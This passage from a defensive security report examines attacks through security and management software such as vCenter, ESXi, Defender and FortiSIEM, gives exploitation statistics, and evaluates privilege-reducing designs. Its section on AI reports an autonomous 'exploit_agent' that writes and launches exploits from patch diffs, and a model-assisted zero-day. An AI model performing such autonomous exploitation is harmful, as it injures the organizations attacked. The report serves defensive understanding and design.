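Quirso suspects that a state-backed or similarly capable group was responsible. It acknowledges that the attacker may have known of the flaw earlier, but thinks the timing suggests the campaign began with the advisory. That seems more likely, because an attacker who already knew of the flaw would have had little reason to wait until administrators were installing the fix.

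Administrators therefore had less than a week, compared with about a day for the victims of Witty in 2004. Those who patched on 6 August may still have been too late, because the patch closed the flaw but did not remove a tool the attacker had installed. The tool makes outgoing connections, which can get past firewalls designed to block incoming ones. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo said there were "two clocks to manage", one for closing the flaw and the other for removing any attacker already inside. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 18 August and recorded its use in ransomware campaigns.

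### BRICKSTORM and weak configuration

Attackers also take over management servers that have no known flaw. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that intruders install on vCenter and other systems to keep long-term access. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reported that Mandiant had been responding to such intrusions in the United States since March 2025, most notably at law firms and online software companies.

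MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, was an earlier victim. *Infiltrating Defenses* (Crumpton and Clancy, 2024) describes how an intruder in MITRE's research network used BRICKSTORM and abused virtual machines through the vpxuser account. They found that the intruder's behaviour matched that of UNC5221, the group Google later renamed Armory Castle.

In other cases, intruders used vCenter to create hidden virtual machines and to steal copies of existing ones to extract credentials, according to Larsen's summary of CISA's findings in *CISA Confirms BRICKSTORM*. The BRICKSTORM backdoor also monitors itself and can reinstall or restart if disrupted.

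Carrera attributed this activity to weak security architecture and identity design, a lack of enforced settings on the hosts, and poor visibility, not to a flaw in VMware's products. Some networks, for example, let a machine at their edge connect directly to vCenter's management pages. An intruder with a stolen password could use those pages to turn on command-line access and install the backdoor. Administrators were allowed to take each of these steps, so Broadcom had nothing to patch.

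Carrera's guide appeared in April 2026, some months before Armory Castle used its vCenter zero-day. Its advice would have made that attack harder too, but most of the measures have limits:

| Carrera's advice | How it hinders an intruder | What it would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Let administrators reach vCenter only from dedicated, hardened workstations | Other machines, including compromised appliances, can't connect to the vulnerable service | An intruder who first takes over one of those workstations |
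| Require a second factor for vCenter's web login | A stolen password is not enough | A flaw that bypasses the login, or a forged token |
| Remove vpxuser's command-line access on ESXi 8.0 and later | Control of vCenter no longer gives a direct way into the host's command line | A login as root, which Armory Castle also used |
| Encrypt domain controllers and keep the keys on a separate server | A copied virtual disk is unreadable | An intruder who also gets into the key server |
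| Block vCenter's outgoing internet connections, apart from updates | A backdoor on vCenter can't contact its owner directly | Data sent out through another machine, such as the BeyondTrust appliance |

The first measure would probably have helped most. An attacker had to reach the directory service over the network to exploit CVE-2026-123890, and Armory Castle reached it from an appliance that presumably didn't need that connection. Keeping vCenter off the public internet would not have been enough, since the group was already inside the network.

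vCenter's own firewall is a poor substitute for separating the networks. In its standard management interface, a rule that admits a backup server often has to admit it to every service, including command-line access. Administrators also control the firewall through the appliance that it protects, so an intruder with the right credentials can turn it off. Carrera recommends using it together with a separate network firewall that vCenter does not control.

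The guide also advises companies to strip ordinary administrator roles of the right to copy or export virtual machines, and to give that right to one closely monitored emergency account. Real-time alerts should cover account changes, because intruders have created an account, installed a backdoor and deleted the account within minutes, which a weekly review would miss. By default vCenter doesn't send a record of shell commands to another machine, so Larsen's *Hardening VMware vSphere Against BRICKSTORM* recommends Linux tools that record activity in detail and detect altered files. Mandiant has published a script that applies many of the recommended settings.

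Companies also need to prepare for recovery. Many run their domain controllers as virtual machines under the same vCenter that relies on them to check administrators' logins. If an attacker encrypts the storage, administrators cannot log in to vCenter, which they would normally use to restore the domain controllers. They then have to restore machines by hand, one ESXi host at a time.

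## What the cases share, and how strong the pattern is

The Witty worm of 2004 and the vCenter intrusions of 2026 have almost nothing in common technically, but in both the attackers got in through software installed to protect or manage other machines. The table compares them with the other main cases.

| Case | What the product had to read | Authority it held | Kind of error | Did attackers use it? | Reach of one compromise |
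|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS products, 2004 (Witty) | Network packets | Enough to overwrite the disk | Memory error | Yes, on about 12,000 computers | One computer, then others by itself |
| Symantec engine, 2016 | Every arriving file | Kernel on Windows, root elsewhere | Memory error | None known | One computer, with the potential to spread |
| Defender engine, 2017 | Files and scripts | SYSTEM | Memory error | None known | One computer |
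| SAML signing keys, 2020 | Login requests | Sign tokens for one organization | Stolen key | Yes | One organization's cloud services |
| Microsoft consumer key, 2023 | Login tokens | Sign tokens for all consumer accounts | Stolen key and a missing check | Yes, at 22 organizations | Nearly any Exchange Online mailbox |
| Okta support system, 2023 | Customers' uploaded files | Stored working session tokens | Stolen password | Yes | Files from 134 customers |
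| CrowdStrike Falcon, 2024 | CrowdStrike's own pattern files | Kernel | Memory error triggered by an update | No attacker involved | 8.5 million computers |
| ESXi, 2025 | Device commands from guests | Control of the host | Memory errors, one caused by a race | Yes | Every guest on one host |
| Entra ID, 2025 | Login tokens | Administer any tenant | Missing check | None known | Almost any tenant |
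| Defender clean-up and updates, 2026 | Files in users' folders | SYSTEM | Mostly misused authority | Yes, three of five flaws | One computer |
| Apex One server, 2026 | Administrators' requests | Command every agent | Directory traversal | At least one attempt | Every agent on one server |
| vCenter, 2026 | Login requests | Administer every host | Predictable login secret | Yes | Every host it managed |

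In most of these cases, the attacker gave the product input it was built to accept, such as a packet, a file or a token, and the product handled it with more authority than the attacker had. CrowdStrike's crash shows that the input need not be hostile. The Okta and SolarWinds intruders fit this description less well, because they took secrets from systems they had already entered by other means.

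How far the damage spread depended more on how the product was organized than on how serious the error was. When many customers share an engine, a signing key or a server, a mistake in it can affect all of them. CrowdStrike's error was a list with one value too few, but it crashed 8.5 million computers because the company had sent the same file to all of them. The Defender flaws of 2026 could give an attacker full control, but only of one computer at a time.

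Several failures came from parts their owners had neglected, such as Symantec's outdated open-source libraries, Microsoft's 2016 consumer key and the old interface to Entra ID. But age doesn't explain every failure, since the Falcon feature that crashed Windows was only five months old.

Defenders also had trouble seeing what was happening inside scanners, hypervisors and identity providers. This makes the table less reliable, because "None known" is weaker evidence for these products than it would be for a word processor.

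Attackers exploited the memory errors in two of the five cases that involved them, but used the stolen secrets, missing checks and misused authority in six of the other seven, if the attempt on Apex One counts. One likely reason is that an attacker who makes a product misuse its own functions doesn't have to get past defences such as ASLR. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the zero-days of 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), similarly says that command injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as a command, often works reliably without the complexity of a memory exploit. Memory errors still made up about 35% of the zero-days in that review.

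The table includes only products that failed, so it can't show how common such failures are. Measuring that would require a count of exploited flaws in all kinds of software.

### How often attackers exploit security products

Google's annual count covers only zero-days that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. Of the 90 Google counted for 2025, 43 were in products made for organizations, the highest number it has recorded, and 21 of those 43 were in security and networking products. For 2024, The Hacker News (2025) reported a total of 75, with 20 in security software and appliances. Google has since raised the 2024 total to 78, and it warns that its figures can change as people discover past incidents.

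The security company VulnCheck keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, separate from CISA's KEV catalogue. It counts a flaw in the year when evidence of exploitation first appears, even if a patch had been available for years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 884 such flaws in 2025. The largest group, with 191 flaws, was in network edge devices, such as firewalls and VPN appliances, which sit between an organization's network and the internet. VulnCheck counted nearly 500 flaws in the first half of 2026, including 68 in edge devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

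Google also counts all exploited flaws, not just zero-days, and edge and security appliances accounted for 14% of that total in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

| Count | Period | All flaws | Group counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, zero-days | 2024, as first published | 75 | 20 in security and networking | 27% |
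| Google, zero-days | 2025 | 90 | 21 in security and networking | 23% |
| VulnCheck, all exploited flaws | 2025 | 884 | 191 in edge devices | 22% |
| VulnCheck, all exploited flaws | First half of 2026 | Nearly 500 | 68 in edge devices | About 14% |
| Google, all exploited flaws | January to August 2026 | 141 | About 20 in edge and security appliances | 14% |

These are large shares for a few kinds of product, but they have not been growing. In VulnCheck's figures, content management systems, the software behind many websites, overtook edge devices in 2026. They had 163 exploited flaws in six months, as many as in all of 2025.

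The groups don't closely match the products in the first table. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025), a summary by Thailand's national computer emergency team, describes the 2024 group as networking software or cybersecurity products, so it probably includes equipment that only moves traffic. Google discusses hypervisors under enterprise software. A stolen signing key isn't a software flaw, so attacks like those on the SolarWinds victims' cloud accounts are largely missing from such counts. The figures mainly cover firewalls and VPN appliances.

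### Firewalls, VPN appliances and FortiSIEM

Firewalls, which decide what traffic may enter a network, and VPN appliances both have to receive traffic from strangers on the internet. Endpoint agents sit behind these devices, so an attacker usually has to get a file or message through to the agent first.

A company might have two firewalls and 10,000 endpoint agents. An attacker who takes over a firewall gains a foothold in the network but still has to break into the computers behind it. Espionage groups often need that foothold most. Charrier and colleagues found that just over half of the zero-day exploitation they could attribute to state-sponsored espionage groups targeted edge devices and security appliances. The Record quotes Google as saying that exploiting security and networking products can lead to "extensive system and network compromises" more efficiently than exploiting end-user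 technology.

The mistakes are often simpler than those in an antivirus engine's emulators and unpackers. Charrier and colleagues commonly found that security and networking products did not properly check their input or users' permissions. They considered these faults fixable with proper standards.

Google counted 14 zero-days in edge devices in 2025 and thinks this is probably an undercount, because most of these devices can't run endpoint detection software. Owners may also keep old appliances for too long. In November 2026, SonicWall was urging customers to replace their Gen 6 firewalls immediately and stop using them at the edge of the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review*.

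FortiSIEM, a different kind of security product, gathers logs from across a company's network so that staff can search them for signs of an attack. Attackers have exploited CVE-2025-64155, a FortiSIEM flaw rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News reports that the flaw was in phMonitor, an internal service that monitors the system's health and runs with elevated privileges. An attacker without a login could send phMonitor a crafted request that changed a command's arguments, allowing the attacker to write a file and run code as the admin user. A second weakness let the attacker overwrite another file and gain root access.

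The FortiSIEM service was a confused deputy, much like Defender's clean-up routine, but anyone who could reach it over the network could exploit it. An attacker with root on the appliance could presumably alter the logs the company would need to investigate the intrusion. In this respect FortiSIEM is more like vCenter and the other management servers than like a firewall.

### Limits of the counts

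The main problem with these figures is that they have no common denominator. If security and networking products made up 5% of the software that organizations run, their 23% of zero-days in 2025 would be more than four times their share. If they made up 25%, attackers would be exploiting them slightly less than average. It also isn't clear what to count. Firewalls would look very bad per installed copy, because a company has so few of them, while endpoint agents would look much better.

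Well-known products also attract more scrutiny. Microsoft Windows accounted for 22 of the 75 zero-days initially counted for 2024. Researchers and attackers have good reason to study widely used software, and one discovery often leads others to search the same code, as happened with vCenter's login flaws. But this scrutiny explains only part of the pattern, since 20 vendors had exactly one exploited zero-day each in 2025.

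Uneven detection may distort the counts in either direction. Google counts only zero-days that somebody has detected and disclosed, so it will miss attacks on appliances that nobody can monitor. But large companies with security products tend to have staff who investigate intrusions, so researchers may learn of more attacks on these companies than on small businesses.

Counts of exploited flaws vary widely with the method used. VulnCheck recorded more than four times as many per month in the first half of 2026 as Google did from January to August. A difference of a few percentage points between two counts is therefore not good evidence of a trend.

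Together, the counts are fairly strong evidence that espionage groups favour edge and security appliances. They provide no comparable evidence that attackers exploit endpoint agents unusually often, even though researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in those agents.

### Whether antivirus does more good than harm

In 2015, after his work on Kaspersky's products, Ormandy argued that security software can considerably increase exposure to targeted attacks. SecurityWeek's *Security Software Increases Exposure to Attacks* reports that he deliberately did not address how well the products work. His point was that people who buy protection against opportunistic malware, which infects whomever it can, should not become easier targets for a determined attacker.

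Kaspersky replied that it had patched the flaws Ormandy had made public and had found no evidence of attacks using them. It also pointed out that he had access to Google's computing power. This is not very reassuring, because Koret had needed far less computing power, and a government that wanted to attack Kaspersky's customers could afford far more than Koret could.

Ormandy's list of faulty features included the inspection of encrypted web traffic, which can weaken a protection the user already has. Normally, a browser checks a website's certificate and sets up an encrypted connection directly with the site. To read the traffic, a security product has to connect to the site in the browser's place, decrypt the contents, and re-encrypt them for the browser using its own certificate. The browser can then check only its connection to the product. If the product accepts a forged certificate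 that the browser would have rejected, the user gets no warning.

Whether a security product is worth its added risk depends partly on who is likely to attack. Suppose it lowers a home user's yearly chance of a malware infection from 10% to 4% but adds a 0.1% chance that someone will break in through the product itself. The user is clearly better off with it. For an embassy whose enemies already have an exploit for that product, the added risk might be 10%, and the embassy might be better off without it. These figures are invented and leave out the product's chance of catching the enemies' other tools.

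A higher infection rate on unprotected machines would support the case for antivirus, but a fair comparison is difficult. Infections are harder to count on machines that have no software to detect them. People who turn protection off may also behave differently online, or use old computers that are easier to infect anyway. Even a careful comparison would mostly measure opportunistic malware, while Ormandy's argument is about targeted attacks.

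The intrusions in the table provide some indirect evidence for endpoint agents. Defender quarantined the BlueHammer program in the attack that Huntress investigated in April 2026. Armory Castle, however, moved between appliances that had no endpoint agents, and the vCenter flaw it used stayed unpatched for more than two months after its first recorded use. Charrier and colleagues think attackers favour edge devices partly because they lack such agents. For most organizations, then, Ormandy's argument seems a better reason to demand safer agents than to remove existing ones.

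### AI systems that find and exploit flaws

This balance could change if AI systems help attackers find more flaws or exploit them faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to Help Net Security's article on the study, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), vendors and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws from January through August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

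Attackers still exploit few flaws, only about one in 431 of those disclosed in 2026. Most of the growth in exploitation came from "n-days", flaws that are already public when attackers use them. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to study patches and turn them into exploits more quickly, but the totals alone can't prove it. Zero-days rose more slowly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. There were 22 in August, but ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) quotes Google's warning that a single campaign or a vendor's release schedule can easily influence a monthly count.

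Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI could let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. This difference may reflect researchers' choices more than AI's abilities, since researchers tend to direct their AI agents at important systems. One agent, Hacktron AI, found such a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support product, which Armory Castle later attacked through a different flaw. Within four days of disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw Hacktron had found, and within a week five more groups were doing so. The discovery let BeyondTrust fix its product, but attackers also learned from the disclosure about a flaw they might not have found themselves.

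VulnCheck's results are less alarming. It attributed 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for all flaws it counted. Anthropic, an AI company, had reported more than 23,000 findings through its Project Glasswing. Only 126 had led to published entries in the public vulnerability database, and attackers had exploited one. VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that, for now, the most capable models are more likely to help defenders than attackers. Project Glasswing is hard to assess because the findings without published entries could include duplicates, minor bugs and serious flaws that vendors have yet to fix.

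The evidence on how quickly attackers exploit flaws is mixed too. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication fell from about 29% to 23%, and the number exploited within 31 days stayed at roughly 200. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a much shorter time from Rapid7's data for the third quarter. The two companies must be counting different sets of flaws. VulnCheck's set includes old flaws that attackers have only just started to exploit, which lengthens the median.

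Individual cases show more directly how attackers use AI. In May 2026, Google described a criminal group's exploit that used a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source administration tool to bypass the tool's second login factor. SiliconANGLE (2026) called it the first confirmed zero-day exploit developed with AI. Google was highly confident that a model had helped, partly because the code included a severity score that the model had made up. The group planned a mass attack but made errors that probably hindered it, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack.

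In August, attackers began a campaign against PaperCut print servers four days after two flaws were disclosed, and hit hundreds of organizations. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that the attacker probably used AI tools to build the exploits and the target list, and gained domain administrator access within minutes of first getting in.

In November, Google reported that it had found a more automated system on an exposed server. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system, called exploit_agent, compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch to find the flaw that the patch fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it without human involvement. The server also held data stolen from victims. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes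 that Google did not show that any of the system's exploits had obtained this data, or say how many organizations were affected. Help Net Security also reports that Google considers the current attack frameworks easier to detect, because they give up stealth for speed.

An AI system that finds flaws by studying patches is most dangerous to products whose owners are slow to install those patches, as many ESXi owners are. Antivirus engines are probably more exposed to searches for new flaws, because AI systems should make it easier for attackers to examine the parsers these engines use for obscure file formats. The vendors can run the same searches, and they have the source code.

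## Designs that shrink the privileged part, tested against the cases

A vendor that only searches its own code for flaws has to find each one before an attacker does. Some designs reduce what an attacker gains from a flaw nobody has found. Some of these take code out of the privileged part of a product or make the code that stays there safer, and others give the product less authority for an attacker to misuse. Measurements exist for several of these designs, mostly from the people who built them.

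### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH lets people log in to remote computers over an encrypted connection. Its server accepts data from strangers but needs root privileges throughout each connection, for example to use the computer's private key and to open a terminal for the user. When a single process did all of this, one programming error could give an attacker root access.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, described how they split the program in two. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts a child process with almost no rights. The child runs under an otherwise unused account, can see only an empty folder, and handles all the network traffic. A login then works like this:

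1. The server has to prove its identity to the user's computer. The child sends the monitor a short digest of the messages exchanged so far, and the monitor signs it. The child never receives the secret key.
2. The child passes on the user's name and password. The monitor checks them and answers yes or no.
3. After a successful login, the child exits and the monitor starts a new one, which has that user's rights and no others.

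The monitor accepts only the requests that make sense at each stage. Before login, for instance, it signs only once, and it shuts down if it receives a request at the wrong time. A sandbox around the whole program could not be this strict, because the operating system doesn't track whether the user has logged in yet.

About 68% of the code, counting the outside libraries OpenSSH relies on, now ran without special privilege. For OpenSSH's own code alone, the share was 75%. The split changed about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines, added about 3,000 new ones, and slowed logins and file transfers by less than 1%.

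Provos and his co-authors estimated from the line counts that two thirds of future errors would give an attacker no extra privilege. This is a rough guess because it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. Better evidence comes from the five known flaws the paper discusses that could have given an attacker root. Privilege separation contains all five, including some that nobody knew about when the team built it. One was in a compression library, where no audit of OpenSSH's own code would have found it. Another was in a function that checked incoming packets for signs of a particular attack, so the security check itself gave attackers a way in. OpenSSH's documentation now describes privilege separation as mandatory.

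The same split would have contained the Symantec flaw of 2016 and the Defender flaw of 2017, but it would have helped less against Witty. An attacker who controls OpenSSH's child process can still open network connections, as Provos and colleagues acknowledged, and Witty only needed to send packets to spread. A restricted process could not have overwritten the disks, but ISS would also have had to block its parser from using the network to stop the worm.

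Privilege separation achieves more when the privileged process handles fewer and simpler requests. It does little about Defender's clean-up flaws of 2026 because Defender's privileged process has a much broader job than OpenSSH's monitor, which handles only a few narrow requests.

### The Rule of 2

Programmers on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, make this kind of decision routinely by following a rule. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows code to combine at most two of the following: untrustworthy input, a language that permits memory errors (such as C or C++), and high privilege.

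Input is untrustworthy if its format is complicated or nobody can vouch for its source. Kernels and hypervisors have the most privilege, but a process with an ordinary user's rights also counts as highly privileged, because it can reach everything that user owns. Symantec's kernel unpacker clearly broke the rule.

A programmer can comply by moving the code into a sandbox, rewriting it in a safer language, or simplifying the input. For example, a sandboxed process can decode a PNG picture and pass on only a plain grid of pixels. An attacker who takes over the sandbox can then send the privileged process nothing more complicated than a grid, which is much easier to read safely than a PNG file. An antivirus engine could do something similar if its sandboxed unpacker returned only a verdict and a few numbers.

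As an exception, the rule lets privileged C++ code read complicated data if cryptography proves that the data came from a company the Chromium project trusts. CrowdStrike's own pattern files would have qualified with a valid signature, so its driver would have complied with the rule. The project still recommends reading trusted data in a sandbox where feasible. The crash supports that advice, because proving where data came from does not protect against the vendor's own mistakes.

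The rule is hard to follow. Chromium's developers acknowledge that it has kept them from shipping features, and the project doesn't fully comply with it. Chrome's networking process on Windows is written in C++, reads data from anyone on the internet, and was not sandboxed by default when Chromium's developers described it. Running a separate networking process for each website would limit the damage from a flaw but greatly increase the number of processes.

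The rule also mainly addresses memory errors. A program can read a file path without any memory error and still be open to directory traversal, so a product that followed the rule could still have had the flaws in the Apex One server and in vCenter's log collector.

### Memory-safe languages

In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler and the running program prevent reads and writes outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. If Symantec had written its unpacker in Rust, the overflow would have failed even though the programmer forgot to check the sizes.

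The best recent data come from Android, Google's operating system for phones. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The usual figure for the industry is about 70%. A share can fall just because other kinds of flaw become more common, so the rate per line of code is more informative. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million lines in its C and C++ code.

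One flaw is a very small sample, but even if five more were undiscovered, the rate would be 1.2 per million lines, still about 800 times lower than for C and C++. A fairer objection is that much of the C and C++ code is older, so people have had longer to find its flaws, and the figures are Google's own. Neither point seems likely to explain a difference this large.

The one potential vulnerability was a buffer overflow in an "unsafe" block of CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library. In these blocks, which hold about 4% of Android's Rust code, the programmer takes over some of the compiler's safety checks. Google caught the mistake before release. Even if it hadn't, Android's memory allocator puts inaccessible pages around large pieces of data, so the overflow would have caused a crash instead of letting an attacker in. Older defences like this remain useful even where most of the code is memory-safe.

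Google found that using Rust sped up development, whereas security measures usually slow it down. Changes in Rust needed about 20% fewer revisions than similar changes in C++ and spent about 25% less time in review. Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, which makes the comparison better than most, though developers may have chosen Rust for the tasks that suit it.

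These gains apply to new code. An antivirus engine with decades of unpackers in C++ is no safer until its vendor rewrites them, and a full rewrite would take years. The vendor could start with the riskiest parts, as Chromium did when it replaced its parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON. For packers that hardly anyone uses, following Koret's advice to delete the old code would take even less work.

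Rust would have prevented the invalid read in CrowdStrike's driver, but perhaps not the crash. If a Rust program tries to read the 21st item in a list of 20, it normally stops, and stopping inside a kernel driver can still crash the computer. To avoid this, the programmer has to specify another response, such as ignoring the detection pattern that caused the error.

### Smaller hypervisors

Hypervisor developers can also remove code altogether. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amazon did this for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for many customers on shared machines. Amazon kept KVM, the part of Linux that uses the processor's virtualization features, but replaced QEMU, the large emulator usually used with KVM and the source of the VENOM floppy-drive flaw.

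| | Firecracker | QEMU |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 50,000 | More than 1.4 million |
| Emulated devices | Network, disk, serial port, part of a keyboard controller | More than 40 |
| System calls (requests to the host's kernel) | 24 permitted by its sandbox | Up to 270 needed |
| Extra memory for each guest | About 3 MB | About 131 MB |
| Network speed into a guest, one connection | 15.6 Gb/s | 23.8 Gb/s |

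Firecracker has no floppy drive, so it could not have had the VENOM flaw. It would probably also have avoided the two ESXi flaws of March 2025 that a guest could reach directly. Firecracker's developers gave guests a plain virtual disk instead of shared folders like those of HGFS, because file systems are large and complex. Lambda also sends its control messages over the ordinary virtual network, so Amazon did not have to add a special channel like VMCI. Firecracker may have flaws of its own, but an attacker has far less code to search for them.

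Most of the companies that run ESXi could not simply switch to Firecracker. It can't run Windows without significant changes, and the domain controllers in these intrusions were Windows machines. It also can't move a running guest to another host, which is how administrators usually empty an ESXi host before they patch it. Amazon patches by replacing a host's entire software image, which is easy because no Lambda guest runs longer than 12 hours. Few companies could replace their database servers that often.

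Firecracker also relies on KVM, which adds about 120,000 lines of code, and on the Linux kernel, which adds many more, so the 96% cut applies to only one layer. Agache and colleagues acknowledged that reusing Linux's components enlarged the trusted computing base. Most of Amazon's cuts would not hinder an attacker who could exploit a flaw in KVM itself.

Xen, another open-source hypervisor, is itself fairly small, but it relies on a privileged control virtual machine that holds the drivers, device emulation and management tools. In 2011, Colp, Nanavati and colleagues split this machine into nine kinds of service machine in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. The services that start the computer and find its hardware shut down before any customer's guest runs. After that, only the Builder, which creates new guests, can still reach any guest's memory.

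The Builder has 13,500 lines of code, while the Linux system in the original control machine had 7.6 million. With the hypervisor's own 280,000 lines included in both totals, the amount of trusted code fell by a factor of about 27. Disk speed hardly changed, and network speed dropped by 1% to 2.5%. The system can also restart the network service from a clean copy, so an attacker has to break in again each time. Restarting it every ten seconds reduced network throughput by 8%, and restarting it every second reduced throughput by 58%.

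Colp and colleagues then checked the design against the known attacks that started inside a guest. It contained all but two, which were both in the hypervisor, a part they had not changed. The containment was sometimes only partial, because an attacker who takes over a shared disk service can still harm the guests that share it. Several of the service machines also run the same Linux kernel, so one kernel flaw might let an attacker into more than one of them.

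Splitting a system helps only if each part ends up with less than full authority. The researcher Joanna Rutkowska made this point in *On Dom0 disaggregation* (2012), a discussion on Xen-devel, the Xen developers' mailing list. One of the new service machines controlled the chipset and another held the system's configuration. She argued that they might as well have been one machine, since either could compromise the whole computer. A developer of the split version replied "Maybe so", but explained that administrators could shut down the chipset service after startup in some configurations, and that the team was dividing the configuration service further to protect it. The developer also admitted that shutting down the chipset service led to poor error handling.

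Few products have gone as far as the 2011 design. According to the Xen wiki's *Dom0 Disaggregation*, Xen's developers had always intended to split the control machine, but it has traditionally remained a single privileged machine. Projects that have pursued the idea include OpenXT and the desktop system Qubes OS.

### Proving the core correct

In 1972, Anderson required that a guard be small enough for people to analyse completely. The seL4 microkernel probably comes closest to this. A microkernel does only what an operating system's core must do, such as keeping programs apart, and leaves drivers and file systems to programs with fewer rights. Klein (2009) announced a computer-checked proof that seL4's code always meets its specification. If the proof's assumptions hold, the verified code contains no buffer overflows, which testing could not establish.

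Later proofs also show, at least for some processors and configurations, that the program the processor runs matches the C code, and that one application can't change another's data or block its access to resources without authorization.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof, seL4 originally had 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long. Building and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, or one person-year for every 300 verified lines. At that rate, Firecracker would take about 170 person-years and QEMU about 4,700. These are only rough estimates of scale, since much of the original effort went into reusable research and tools, but large programs may be harder to verify per line than small ones.

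The seL4 project claims that nobody has found a mistake in the verified code since it completed the proof in 2009. People have found mistakes in the unverified parts, including support for several processor cores and for Intel-type virtualization. This is strong evidence that the proof works. But the project is still far from a verified replacement for ESXi, because a hypervisor for company servers would need both features.

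seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what else could go wrong. The project assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and that devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets can't leak does not cover timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

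A verified kernel also enforces whatever permissions it is given, including bad ones. It would not have stopped Hardy's compiler or Defender's clean-up routine, because both had permission for what they did. Verification is therefore most useful for the layer that isolates sandboxed parts from each other, where the rules are simple and a single mistake breaks all of the isolation.

### Confidential computing

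The smaller hypervisors can still read their guests' memory. Confidential computing prevents this by having the processor encrypt each guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't access, so software on the host can read only encrypted data. In a step called attestation, the processor signs a statement about the software the guest started with, and the guest's owner checks the signature before sending the guest any secrets. The guest can then receive the key to its encrypted disk, which the host can't read either.

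An intruder who had escaped onto an ESXi host would have found it much harder to read passwords from a guest's memory or copy a domain controller's data. But ransomware would have worked almost as well as before, because an attacker who controls the hypervisor can still delete the guest's encrypted disk or encrypt it a second time.

The guest's owner also has to trust some new things, including the processor, its internal software and the keys behind attestation. Those keys resemble an identity provider's signing key. Anyone who extracted an attestation key might be able to make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one and so receive the owner's secrets. The guest's drivers also become more exposed. Programmers usually wrote them assuming the host was honest, but the drivers now have to treat every reply from a virtual device as a possible attack.

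Memory encryption is weaker against somebody who can open the server. Equipment placed between the processor and its memory captures only encrypted data, but if the processor doesn't check that the data is current, it may accept an old copy. Confidential computing can remove the host's software from the trusted computing base, but it is much harder to remove the people who have physical access to the hardware.

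### Narrower authority

The measures described so far do nothing about an attacker who holds a valid key or password, or who issues commands through a legitimate console. To limit that attacker, a company has to restrict what each key, account and server is allowed to do, and for how long.

With short-lived credentials, an administrator has no standing rights and requests temporary ones for each task. Someone who needs high privilege for five hours a week would then hold it about 3% of the time, so a stolen session would usually give an attacker little. However, an intruder can wait until the administrator receives the rights. The service that grants them also becomes as attractive a target as any other identity provider, and anyone who steals its signing key can issue new credentials whenever the old ones expire.

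Two-person approval applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of two separately held keys. It makes most sense for rare and powerful commands, such as installing new code on every agent or exporting a domain controller's disk. If the management server checks for the second approval, an attacker who controls the server can skip the check. The agents or hosts therefore have to check it, and at least one approval key has to be kept somewhere the server can't reach. This arrangement would have greatly limited what an attacker could install through the Apex One server. It would probably not have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, because a second person reviewing the July update would have seen a file that had passed every test.

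Companies can also administer their most sensitive systems separately. If ten management servers each control 1,000 agents, an intruder who takes over one server controls a tenth of the machines. The benefit disappears if all ten accept the same stolen password, or if all have the same flaw and can be reached from the same network. Ten servers are also more work to patch than one.

The split version of Xen had a good way to enforce this kind of separation. Each set of management tools could control only the guests it had asked the Builder to create, and the hypervisor blocked any attempt to manage others. By contrast, vCenter's vpxuser account had high privilege on every host. If ESXi hosts had enforced a limit like Xen's, and a separate server had managed the domain controllers, Armory Castle would have needed to take over that server too.

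### Whether less privilege means less visibility

Security vendors can object that a product with fewer rights can monitor less. A scanner can't recognize malware in a file it isn't allowed to read, and an agent outside the kernel gets only the information the operating system provides.

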